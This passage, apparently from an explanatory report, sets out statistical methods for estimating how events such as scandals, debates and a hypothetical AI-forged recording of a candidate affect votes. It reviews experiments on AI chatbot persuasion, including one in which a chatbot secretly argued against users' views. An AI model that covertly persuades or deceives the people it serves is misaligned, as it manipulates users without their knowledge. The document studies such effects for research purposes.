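The event also sets off reactions, such as denials, press coverage and official statements. The comparison measures the combined effect of the event and these reactions, so it may not show what a similar event with different reactions would do.

Researchers can check whether the two groups are similar in age, education and place of residence, and can adjust for differences. They should not adjust for opinions that the event could have changed, such as party loyalty after a party scandal. Narrowing the comparison to a few days on either side of the event reduces the influence of trends but leaves fewer interviews.

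These problems are common. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, a preprint, reports more than 45 million placebo tests, or checks for effects of events that never happened, using surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. The standard method should find a false effect in about 5 percent of these tests, but it did so more than twice as often. The main causes were existing trends in opinion and changes in who responded as fieldwork went on.

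### How many interviews it takes

Even with exact dates and no competing events, a before-and-after comparison needs enough interviews to detect the effect. Researchers commonly plan for 80 percent power, meaning the study has an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Score each respondent +1 for Clinton and −1 for Trump, so that the average score is her lead. In a close race these scores have a variance of about 1. If *n* people answer before the event and *n* others answer after it, the standard error of the change in the lead is the square root of 2/*n*. To give 80 percent power, the true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Therefore:

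*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ change in the lead)²

A one-point change is 0.01, so *n* is about 157,000 on each side of the event.

| Change in the lead | Interviews needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 9,800 |
| 2 points | 39,000 |
| 1 point | 157,000 |
| 0.8 points | 245,000 |

With 1,000 interviews on each side of the event, the smallest detectable change in the lead is about 12.5 points. A single pair of ordinary polls therefore provides almost no evidence of whether an event moved the lead by one or two points in either direction. Combining many polls helps, but the formula assumes simple random samples, and real samples need weighting, which usually increases the number of interviews required. Extra interviews also don't correct for differential non-response. If Clinton's supporters become less willing to answer, a poll of 157,000 people will show a swing against her even if no one has changed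 their vote.

Interviewing the same people twice is much more efficient than polling different people each time, because most people don't change their minds, so they add no noise to the comparison. In the 2012 Xbox panel, about 3 percent of people changed their answer around the first debate, including the 0.7 percent who moved directly between the two main candidates. At that rate, a panel of about 4,000 people could detect a one-point change in the lead, assuming the panel resembles the electorate and everybody answers both times.

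### Applying this to AI incidents

The effect of the Dunmore recording would be harder to measure than that of the Comey letter. The recording appeared two days before the vote, when most pollsters had finished their interviews. Comparing the last polls with the result would not isolate its effect, because polls can easily miss by more than any effect it could plausibly have had. Analysts who found interviews from the final days would need to sort them by the day each person answered, not by the publication date. They would also need to know when the recording began to spread, which may be earlier than the first news report and much earlier than the date an archive added the incident.

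Analysts need several polls from the weeks before the event to check whether a trend was already under way. This check is especially important for deliberate fakes, because forgers choose when to release them. A rival's aide might release a fake recording because Dunmore is recovering in the polls. Analysts can also make the same before-and-after comparison for dates when nothing happened. If one in three weekends of the campaign shows a similar drop, the drop after the recording is weak evidence that the recording caused it.

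The first rival event to list would be the true story about Dunmore's back taxes. To separate its effect from the recording's, analysts would have to find voters who heard one story and not the other. People who had already voted by post had heard neither when they voted, so comparing their ballots with later ones, as McCrary did for the letter, would at best estimate the joint effect of the weekend's news.

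Any finding should include the smallest effect the study could have detected. Dunmore lost by 0.6 points. By the formula above, detecting a change that small would take about 436,000 interviews before and the same number after, in a state where a million people voted. With 2,400 before and 2,400 after, pollsters could reliably have detected only a change of about eight points or more. An accurate report of a null result would then be "We found no significant change, and could have detected a change of eight points or more."

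The method can work better for outcomes other than votes, such as share prices. Trades are recorded at exact times, and thousands may follow a company's announcement that its AI system has failed, although other news can still arrive in the same hour. The method works worse when exposure builds up gradually. Kennedy and colleagues noted that fake news and Russian interference in 2016 emerged over time, leaving no clear date at which to look for a change. A chatbot that gains users over two years and a steady flow of AI-made political posts also lack such a date.

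## Comparing many debates, scandals and surprises

The Comey letter happened only once, so more analysis of the same few days of polling cannot fully separate its effect from whatever else influenced voters that week. Researchers learn more by studying many events of the same kind. Other news helps a candidate about as often as it hurts, so its effects largely cancel out across dozens of events. The results also show how large such effects usually are. If past events rarely moved the vote by more than a point, chance probably accounts for much of a four-point estimate for a new event.

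### Fifty-six television debates

Televised debates between party leaders make a convenient reference class because they happen often, on known dates and before very large audiences. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) combines surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, with 253,000 observations. Every day before each election, interviewers asked new people how they meant to vote, and after the election they asked most of them how they had voted.

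Le Pennec and Pons called a voter consistent if the two answers matched, and inconsistent if they differed or if the voter had been undecided in the first interview. Among people interviewed 60 days before the election, 71 percent were consistent, compared with 88 percent of those interviewed the day before. At least 17 percent of voters therefore settled on their choice in the last two months. The 12 percent who were still inconsistent on the last day may have decided at the last minute or misreported their vote, so the true share lies between 17 and 29 percent. A much higher share of voters, 48 percent, recalled deciding during the campaign.

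The surveys covered 56 debates, held between 5 and 44 days before the vote. If a debate helped people decide, those interviewed in the three days after it should have been more consistent than those interviewed that day, most of whom answered before it began. But consistency rises anyway as an election approaches. Because the debates took place at different points in different campaigns, Le Pennec and Pons could subtract that normal rise, which would be impossible with a single debate.

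The debates had no detectable effect on consistency. It was 0.7 points lower on average in the three days after a debate, well within the range of chance. The data rule out an average increase of more than about 0.5 points, or 3 percent of the 17-point rise over the two months.

Consistency is a better measure here than support for one side. If half of all debates won votes for the incumbent and half for the challenger, the average change in the incumbent's support would be zero, even though every debate mattered. Consistency would rise in both cases, because a voter who permanently changes their mind because of a debate is inconsistent if interviewed before it and consistent if interviewed after it.

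The measure can still miss some effects. A debate might win back a candidate's straying supporters permanently while attracting some of the opponent's supporters for a few days. Consistency would rise in the first group and fall in the second, and the average might not change. Le Pennec and Pons therefore also measured how far each day's voting intentions were from the final result, and debates did not narrow that gap either. They did find weak evidence of short-lived movement, with voting intentions shifting by 1.4 points more from one day to the next in the three days after a debate than on the day itself. The study also can't show how an election without debates would have differed, since parties may choose different leaders when they know their leaders will have to debate.

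An average effect of 0.5 points could matter in a close race. If one voter in 200 switched sides, the lead would change by one point, and Joan Dunmore lost by 0.6 points. Even if the average effect is zero, a single debate could have had an unusually large one. When Le Pennec and Pons estimated the debates separately, 30 of the 52 estimates were negative, 22 were positive and none stood out, but each was based on too few interviews to be reliable by itself.

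### What scandals cost incumbents

A damaging recording is more like a scandal than a debate, because candidates prepare for debates for weeks. Basinger (2013) collected scandals involving members of the US Congress between 1990 and 2010 and compared each member's winning margin before and after. The margins of House members hit by scandal fell by 4.3 points on average, while those of other House incumbents rose by 1.7, a difference of six points. In a two-candidate race, that equals about three points of vote share. The difference in margins for senators was 10.5 points, based on far fewer cases.

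Individual results varied widely around these averages. Steve LaTourette, an Ohio Republican, won by 48 points in 2002 and by 26 in 2004, after an affair with his chief of staff became public. The scandal may not explain the whole 22-point drop. The changes in scandal-free members' margins had a standard deviation of 15.7 points, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, about one scandal-free member in 15 loses at least that much.

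Hirano and Snyder (2012), in *Primary Elections and Political Accountability*, found much larger losses. Scandal-hit House members who ran again between 1978 and 2008 lost about 10 points of vote share in general elections and 16 points in primaries. Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they counted. Hirano and Snyder included only scandals serious enough to prompt an official investigation or coverage in a specialist weekly on Congress. They also credited unopposed incumbents with 100 percent of the vote, so a member who ran unopposed and then, after a scandal, won 65 to 35 was recorded as losing 35 points. Basinger had to leave out members who had been unopposed before their scandal.

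More recent work also finds vote losses. Good Authority, a website where political scientists describe their research, reports that members of Congress whom auditors found to have broken campaign finance law did about five points worse at the next election than members who were not audited. *Facing the Public* covers scandals among elected state judges from 2000 to 2023 and finds that incumbents lost more votes when newspapers ran more articles. But Rottinghaus's *Do Scandals Matter?* finds that the consequences of scandals between 1972 and 2021 varied between periods and institutions, so a set of mostly Watergate-era cases could be a poor guide to an election in 2026.

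Selection affects all of these averages and can bias them in either direction. Scandals, like forgeries, may cluster among candidates who were already in trouble, because reporters and opponents have more reason to investigate those candidates. This would make scandals look more damaging than they are. Basinger's method partly corrects for this by comparing members with their own earlier results, but it can't correct for a decline that was already under way.

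Withdrawals have the opposite effect. More than a third of the scandal-hit members in Hirano and Snyder's data retired without running again. Basinger found that scandal-hit members were more than twice as likely to retire, resign or lose a primary as to lose the general election. WAMC's *What does it mean if political scandals matter less* (2026) describes two House members who resigned that April, a Texas Republican and a California Democrat who denies the allegations against him. Voters will not get to judge either of them at the polls, so neither can be included in an average of lost votes.

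In an invented example, a third of incumbents would lose 4 points because of a scandal, another third would lose 10 and the rest 16, an average loss of 10. If everyone who would lose 16 points retires, the average loss among those who run is only 7.

Averages from ordinary scandals may underestimate the effect of a fake recording released two days before an election, because candidates badly hurt by an ordinary scandal can withdraw before the vote, while the recording's target has no time to do so. The averages may also overestimate the effect, because ordinary scandals have months to spread and many of the stories are true.

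### Comparison groups and synthetic control

Comparing scandal-hit members with other incumbents is one example of a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the unaffected group

McCrary used the same method for the Comey letter. Its weakness is again that the group assumed to be unaffected may have been affected, as a German example shows. In March 2021, shortly before elections in two German states, several national MPs from the governing CDU/CSU came under suspicion of corruption. Rudolph (2025), in *Can individual MPs damage their party's brand*, compared postal votes cast before the news with in-person votes cast after it, allowing for earlier trends in both groups. The scandal lowered the party's vote share by about four points, and the damage extended to the state that had no implicated member. A researcher who treated that state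 as unaffected would have missed much of the effect.

Sometimes an event affects one place and no other place resembles it closely enough. Researchers can then use synthetic control, which builds a counterfactual from a weighted mix of unaffected places. They choose the weights so that the mix tracks the affected place as closely as possible before the event, and then compare the two afterwards:

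effect = outcome in the affected place − weighted average outcome in the unaffected places

Suppose that Dunmore's party won these percentages of the vote in her state and in two others where no fake recording appeared.

| | Three elections ago | Two elections ago | Last election | This election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 46 | 51 | 47 | 49.5 |
| State B | 50 | 51 | 53 | 51.5 |
| Half A, half B | 48 | 51 | 50 | 50.5 |
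| Dunmore's state | 48 | 51 | 50 | 49.7 |

Neither state alone matches Dunmore's, but an equal mix of the two matches it exactly in the first three elections. The mix then predicts 50.5 percent, and she won 49.7 percent. The estimated effect is therefore a drop of 0.8 points, enough to have lost her the election.

That estimate would be weak evidence that the recording caused the gap. It also includes the effects of everything else peculiar to her state that year, such as the story about her back taxes. A match over three elections could also be a coincidence, so researchers normally repeat the calculation for each unaffected state as if it had been the affected one. If half of those states show gaps larger than 0.8 points, the gap in Dunmore's state is not unusual. Large gaps would be likely because contests for governor depend so much on the candidates. The method suits outcomes that change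 smoothly and have a long record, such as a state's death rate from a particular cause.

Both methods need a place that the event did not reach, but national news like the Comey letter reaches everywhere, as does a chatbot released everywhere on the same day. Researchers could use a mix of foreign countries as the comparison, but it is unlikely to track an American campaign from week to week. They could also compare places where many people use a chatbot with places where few do, but this would show only the difference between heavier and lighter use and miss any effect common to both.

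### Football, sharks and placebo tests

Placebo tests look for effects where there was no event. Two long disputes over odd influences on voters show what these tests can establish and how they differ from other checks.

In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that the party in power in the United States did better in places where the local college football team had won in the ten days before the election. *Determining false-positives requires considering the totality of evidence* (Healy, Malhotra and Mo, 2015) puts the effect at 1.61 points, based on wins that the betting odds had not predicted. Because the odds already reflect how good a team is, these surprise wins are close to random, so a confounder is unlikely to explain the result.

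The political scientists Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes had no objection to the design but suspected the result was a fluke. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, in the Journal of Politics, explains their reasoning. Because fifty years of games can't be rerun, they asked what else should be true if football affected votes. The effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is running for re-election. Professional games should matter too. None of these predictions held.

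Healy and colleagues replied that the critics had ignored the betting odds and a separate survey experiment during a basketball tournament, and that the extra tests assumed voters were more capable than research suggests. Their point about voters' abilities is fair for re-election, since someone in a bad mood may punish the governing party whoever its candidate is. It doesn't explain why the effect was no stronger among people who follow the sport.

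Two of the original researchers then joined Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber to add data from later elections. The estimated effects shrank but mostly kept the same sign, and the team concluded that the evidence broadly supported the original claim. Fowler and Montagnes objected that the enlarged dataset still contained the results they suspected of being a fluke. For example, if 1,000 cases show an effect of three points purely by luck, and 400 new cases show −0.5, the combined estimate is still two points. In the new data alone, most of the football estimates had the opposite sign from the original claim. In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), Graham and colleagues conceded that the evidence was weaker than earlier research had suggested, but thought their critics overstated the case. Pooling old and new data makes sense for estimating the size of an effect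 that researchers already believe in, but only new data can test whether a surprising result was luck. In *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events* (2021), Müller and Kneafsey matched almost a century of Irish election results with sports results and found no effect.

The other dispute concerns shark attacks that killed four people on the New Jersey coast in the summer of 1916. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three points that November in the four counties that depended most on beach tourism, and they used this as evidence that voters punish leaders for things outside their control.

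Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, examined all 97 fatal attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012, including the many that nobody had connected with an election. On average, an attack lowered the vote for the president's party by 0.5 points in the county where it happened, but this effect was not statistically significant. They then ran nearly 600 placebo tests, comparing coastal with inland counties in states and years without attacks. The difference was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32 percent of the tests and statistically significant in 27 percent, compared with the expected 5 percent.

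Achen and Bartels (2018) replied in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* that nobody should be surprised when coastal counties vote differently from inland ones, and that sharks could still have influenced the election even if many other things did too. The placebo tests can't prove the effect was zero, as they say. But if coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones for unrelated reasons, a coastal swing in 1916 is weak evidence that sharks were responsible. The tests show how much larger the uncertainty is than the original calculation implied. Some of that uncertainty may be avoidable in New Jersey, where Achen and Bartels used local history to decide which counties to compare, but local knowledge also gives researchers more room to choose, perhaps without noticing, the comparison that favors their conclusion.

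### Combining one estimate with its class

A class of past events can do more than provide a warning, because a standard formula combines its evidence with an estimate for one event. Suppose that pollsters interviewed nearly 9,000 voters before the Dunmore recording appeared and as many afterwards, and found that her lead had fallen by two points. The standard error is 1.5 points. Suppose also that comparable events in the past had an average effect of zero, and that their true effects had a standard deviation, or spread, of one point. Each piece of evidence gets a weight equal to one divided by the square of its uncertainty:

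combined estimate = (2 ÷ 1.5² + 0 ÷ 1²) ÷ (1 ÷ 1.5² + 1 ÷ 1²) = 0.89 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.6

The poll is less precise than the past events, so it gets about 31 percent of the weight and they get 69 percent. The best estimate is that the recording reduced Dunmore's lead by about 0.6 points rather than two. The uncertainty is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or about plus or minus 0.8 points.

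The chance that the recording cost her more than her 0.6-point losing margin depends heavily on the class:

| Average effect in the class | Spread | Combined estimate | Chance the recording was decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No class used | – | 2.0 ± 1.5 | 82% |
| 0 | 3 | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 77% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 51% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 ± 0.8 | 80% |

Someone who relies only on the poll would call a decisive effect likely, while someone who thinks late campaign stories hardly ever matter would look at the same poll and call it unlikely. Stating the reference class at least shows where they disagree.

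The spread has to describe the true effects, which vary less than the estimated ones because each estimate includes its own noise. In Basinger's figures, the changes in scandal-hit members' margins had a standard deviation of 19.2 points, compared with 15.7 for scandal-free members, so most of the variation has nothing to do with scandals. If ordinary ups and downs were the same size in both groups, the scandals' true effects had a standard deviation of about 11 points (the square root of 19.2² − 15.7²). A class with effects this varied would barely change the poll's estimate of two points. A narrower class, such as accusations that emerge in the last week, would be more informative if researchers could find enough cases.

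The formula also assumes that effects follow a bell curve. If most events have no effect and a few have large effects, it will shrink the estimates of those large effects too much.

### Events without precedent

Achen and Bartels mainly objected that the 1916 attacks didn't belong on the list of 97. That year, shore resorts had 75 percent of their rooms empty in high season, the attacks made news across the country, and people explicitly blamed Wilson. An ordinary shark attack has none of these features, so they would not expect it to affect votes. People make the same argument about AI, since no campaign before the 2020s faced convincing voice clones that anyone could make in minutes.

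An analyst should still use a class despite this objection, but choose it carefully. Every event is new in some respects, and a class is still useful if the event would affect the outcome in a familiar way. A voter who believes the Dunmore recording is reacting to a late story about a broken promise, which is an old kind of event. The new features could make the effect larger, because people trust a voice they recognise, or smaller, because they have learned to suspect fakes. An analyst who is unsure should choose a wider spread. In Dunmore's case, raising the spread from one point to three moves the estimate from 0.6 to 1.6 points. Using no class is the same as assuming an infinite spread, which makes a 20-point effect as plausible in advance as a half-point one.

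Analysts should also write down the features that define a class before looking at the outcomes. Achen and Bartels named economic losses, publicity and explicit blame, and suspected that the vast majority of the other 96 attacks lacked them, but they did not check the cases. An analyst who skips these steps can keep narrowing a class until only the striking case is left.

They also pointed out that the share of irrelevant events that influence elections may be tiny even when the share of elections influenced by some irrelevant event is substantial. The same reasoning applies to AI. If only one fake in 500 were decisive but forgers released 5,000, about ten contests would have the wrong winner. A small average effect per incident therefore doesn't show that the total effect is small.

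### A reference class for AI incidents

Fowler and Hall could test whether shark attacks reduce the incumbent's vote because a research institute had listed every known fatal attack, whether or not an election followed. No similar list exists for AI incidents, and archives built from news coverage over-represent fakes whose targets did badly.

Selective reporting alone can make fakes appear to have a large effect. Suppose 200 candidates each face a fake recording in the last week of a campaign, and none of the recordings changes a single vote. Candidates' support still moves between the last polls and the result, with a standard deviation of, say, two points, so about 32 of the 200 will fall by more than two points. If reporters cover only those 32, the average fall in the published cases will be about three points.

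A useful class would therefore need a rule for including incidents regardless of what happened next. Researchers studying election fakes might include every fabricated recording of a candidate that fact-checkers identified in the last two weeks of a statewide race, whether the candidate won or lost and whether or not anyone complained. They would need the same information about similar races without a fake, and the same measure of the outcome in every race, such as the result minus the average of the last polls. They would also need to know roughly how many voters each fake reached, since a class made up mostly of fakes that a few hundred people heard is weak evidence about one that reached half the state.

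The class would also have to be large. If late movements have a standard deviation of two points, researchers would need about 125 fakes, and many more races without them, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average loss of half a point. With 20 fakes, the smallest detectable effect would be about 1.25 points, more than twice the loss that would have decided Dunmore's race.

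## Experiments, and the arithmetic of reach and persuasion

Nobody has assembled a large, unselected set of AI fakes, so analysts can't look up how many votes a candidate usually loses to a fake recording. They can instead estimate how many voters the recording reached and how many of those it persuaded. Play counts and surveys give a rough idea of reach. The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments that randomly assign who receives a message.

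### What random assignment settles

Random assignment removes, on average, the differences between groups that would have existed anyway. If a coin toss decides which of 2,000 voters hear a recording, the two groups will have a similar mix of ages, party loyalties, opinions of the candidate, and traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups comes from the recording or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

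Even a randomized experiment differs from an election in several ways. Researchers pay survey participants to hear a recording to the end, while a voter at home may scroll past it after three seconds. Participants often hear only one side, whereas Dunmore spent two days denying the recording. Many experiments measure opinion a minute after the message, but the effect of a campaign message has to last until election day. Most also record what people say they would do rather than what they do.

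Field experiments reduce these problems by sending messages to randomly chosen people in ordinary life and then finding out how they voted. But researchers can't ethically release a forged recording of a real candidate to half a state, so the closest experiments use true reports of corruption, ordinary campaign material or chatbots that argue about policy.

### Thirty-two points or none

*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined experiments on how voters respond when they learn that a politician is corrupt. In survey experiments, where people read about a candidate and say how they would vote, this information lowered the candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments, the effect was about zero.

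Both kinds of experiment use random assignment, so confounding can't explain the gap. Incerti attributes it to design. Survey participants know they are supposed to disapprove of corruption, and they can reject a hypothetical corrupt candidate without giving anything up, while a real voter may have to abandon their own party. Some surveys make the choice harder by describing two candidates who differ in several ways, so rejecting the corrupt one may mean losing a policy the respondent likes.

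The field result of zero isn't necessarily right either. If one voter in ten reads a leaflet, and the leaflet lowers support for the politician by five points among those who read it, the overall loss is half a point, which most field experiments are too small to detect. Incerti partly attributes the small effects to weak treatments and to non-compliance, meaning that people assigned to get the information never take it in.

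Someone could therefore cite sound experiments to argue that the Dunmore recording had a huge effect or none at all. A reader can learn little from an experiment's result without knowing whether participants chose to pay attention and whether they cast a real vote.

### Campaign contact close to an election

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, tested whether campaign contact and advertising change people's choice of candidate. They combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, in which canvassers from a national organisation spoke to voters at their doors. In the existing experiments, the average estimated effect of contact in the last two months before a general election was to raise a candidate's vote share by 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Their best guess was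 that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

Earlier contact looked more effective. When campaigns reached voters more than two months before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average gain was about two points, but it had disappeared in the studies that measured again later. Contact also moved the vote by about three points in single-issue referendums. Kalla and Broockman think it works better there because ballot measures have no party label. In a general election, most voters know which party they prefer, and by the last weeks they have already heard the arguments that matter to them.

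An old objection to findings like these is that campaigns persuade people but cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman answer that most of their evidence comes from experiments that randomised individuals. An opponent who doesn't know which voters received a leaflet can't reply only to them, so a reply would reach both the treated and control groups and leave the difference between them intact.

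Kalla and Broockman's result is a good benchmark for a routine leaflet, but the Dunmore recording gave voters something they had not heard before, two days before the vote. Kalla and Broockman also found a rare exception to their rule, when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and opponents work unusually hard to identify the voters who would object to it. Rogers and Nickerson studied a mailing of this kind, which moved the vote by 3.9 points. Closing rural hospitals is an unpopular position, but Dunmore never held it, and the forger made no effort to identify the voters who would object. Kalla and Broockman also say that their estimates don't cover the effects of media coverage, through which much of the story would have spread.

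### What chatbots do when people listen

Most of the recent experiments on AI and politics test conversations rather than fakes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents one of the best-known sets. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters 1.5 points towards him. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about ten points. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

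A ten-point shift on such a scale doesn't mean that ten percent of people changed sides. If everyone who rated Harris at 20 out of 100 moves to 24, their average rating rises by four points without anyone changing their vote.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports much larger experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved agreement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale.

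Some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive, which implies that the message moved people by about seven points. A forged recording is more like the message than the conversation, because listeners can't ask it questions. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many commentators fear most, added less than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion more, but the most persuasive models then made fewer accurate claims.

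The size of the effect also depends on what the AI is compared with. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested chatbots against people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI moved it 4.6 points further. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly.

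People often confuse the effect of a persuasive conversation with the effect of using AI to conduct it. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points compared with no persuasive conversation, which measures the first effect, and by four or five points more than a skilled human did, which measures the second. For the Dunmore recording, the second comparison would be with a voice actor, and the AI's ability to write 300 words in a second would give a forged clip no advantage.

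### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Experiments that measure only opinions may be a poor guide to voting, which is an action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In one experiment, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat. In the other, the difference was 19.7 points.

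The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment. Facts changed the minds of people who had not supported the cause, while the gain in signatures came mainly from people who already did. An opinion poll could therefore miss an AI campaign that worked by getting sympathisers to act. However, signing a petition is easy, and none of these people had to go out and vote.

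Several experiments checked how long the changes lasted:

| Experiment | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British policy issues | – | One month on | 36–42% |
| Chatbot on college tuition for undocumented immigrants | 13 points | 5 points after about five weeks | 38% |
| Chatbot presenting social media favourably | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks | 60% |

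About half of the effect remained after roughly a month. But few people around these participants were arguing about the topic once the experiment ended. Before an election, the other side responds, and Kalla and Broockman found that early gains had disappeared by the time people voted.

### Persuading people who didn't sign up for it

The tuition experiment comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared chatbots with human-made campaign videos. In two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, the chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive. The researchers then tried to find out what it would cost to get ordinary people to talk to the chatbot.

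The researchers bought adverts from Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to chat. About $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations. When they also offered a dollar for taking part, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred. Assuming that each conversation had the same effect as in the survey, they estimated that each vote gained would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video adverts.

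That comparison favours the chatbot, because the researchers assumed that video adverts work only 1 percent as well in real life as in a survey but applied no discount to the chatbot. The 1 percent was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. Using the median estimate of 14 percent, a vote gained through video would cost about $7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, but their conclusion about scale is firmer. Even with no discount to the chatbot's effect, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce roughly 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

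The most realistic test so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' existing views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

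The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the campaign had an effect of 1 point and the conversation had an effect of 21 points.

Part of the reason is that 40 percent of the people in the secret campaign never encountered the topic, even though the researchers paid participants to chat and added features that nudged them towards economics. But among people who did get the message, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A typical secret argument named the policy in 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. People who received more of the secret arguments did not change their minds more.

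The result is good evidence against large covert shifts, but weaker evidence about the small shifts that could decide close races. The one-point effect on the imaginary vote has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 3.8 points or more. The researchers also restrained the chatbot to avoid suspicion, so a company that cared less about getting caught might have a larger effect. Even with this restraint, participants rated the service as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

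### The persuasion rate

Experiments and natural comparisons report their effects in different units, which makes them hard to combine. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan proposed a common measure, the persuasion rate. It estimates the share of people who act as a message urges because they received it, counting only those who would not have done so anyway:

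persuasion rate = (difference in the share who act ÷ difference in the share exposed) × (1 ÷ share not already persuaded)

Suppose half the voters in one group of towns see a party's leaflet and nobody in a similar group does. The party wins 51 percent of the vote in the first group and 50 percent in the second. The vote differs by 1 point and exposure by 50 points, so the first term is 0.02. Half the voters already supported the party, so the second term is 2, and the persuasion rate is 4 percent. The leaflet added only one point to the vote because half the voters never saw it and half of those who did already supported the party.

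DellaVigna and Kaplan applied the measure to the conservative channel Fox News, which had reached the cable systems of about a fifth of American towns by 2000. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than elsewhere. The implied persuasion rate ranged from 3 to 28 percent depending on how they counted the audience, because a smaller audience would have to be more strongly persuaded to produce the same change in votes. An analyst who takes a persuasion rate from a study therefore has to use that study's definition of exposure.

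In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, everyone assigned to the open conversation had it, so its persuasion rate on the imaginary vote was at least 21 percent. The secret campaign raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points and the vote by 1 point, so its persuasion rate was at least 2 percent, though the uncertainty around the 1-point effect is wide.

### Working out what the recording could have done

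With a plausible persuasion rate, analysts can estimate the effect of a message by multiplying three quantities:

share of voters moved = share reached who could be moved × share of them who switch × share of that effect lasting to election day

The first quantity is much smaller than the audience. Suppose 300,000 of the million voters in Dunmore's state hear the recording. If half of them were going to vote against her anyway, that leaves 150,000. If a third of those have already voted by post, the recording could change the votes of 100,000 people, or 10 percent of the electorate.

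If 2 percent of them switch to her opponent and half of those still support him on election day, the recording moves 0.1 percent of voters, or 1,000 people. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, for a total of 2,000 votes, or 0.2 points. She lost by 0.6 points, so the recording probably hurt her but did not decide the election.

| What changes | Reached and movable | Switch | Effect lasting | Change in margin |
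|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.2 points |
| Nobody switches back | 10% | 2% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| Three times the reach | 30% | 2% | 50% | 0.6 points, a tie |
| Three times the persuasion | 10% | 6% | 50% | 0.6 points, a tie |
| Twice the reach and twice the persuasion | 20% | 4% | 50% | 0.8 points, decisive |

Durability alone couldn't have made the recording decisive, because Dunmore would have lost only 0.4 points even if the effect had been permanent. Tripling the reach would mean that nearly every voter in the state had heard the recording. Investigators should therefore put most of their effort into estimating the switching rate, which is also the quantity they know least about.

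Kalla and Broockman's results provide a stricter check. The most optimistic rate they allow for ordinary campaign contact is one voter persuaded for every 175 contacted. If the recording worked at that rate, it would have had to reach more than half of all voters to change the winner. The rate already applies to votes on election day, so it needs no further reduction for fading. An analyst who thinks the recording was decisive has to argue that it was much more persuasive than a campaign's usual material. That is a reasonable argument for a shocking false promise, but it needs evidence.

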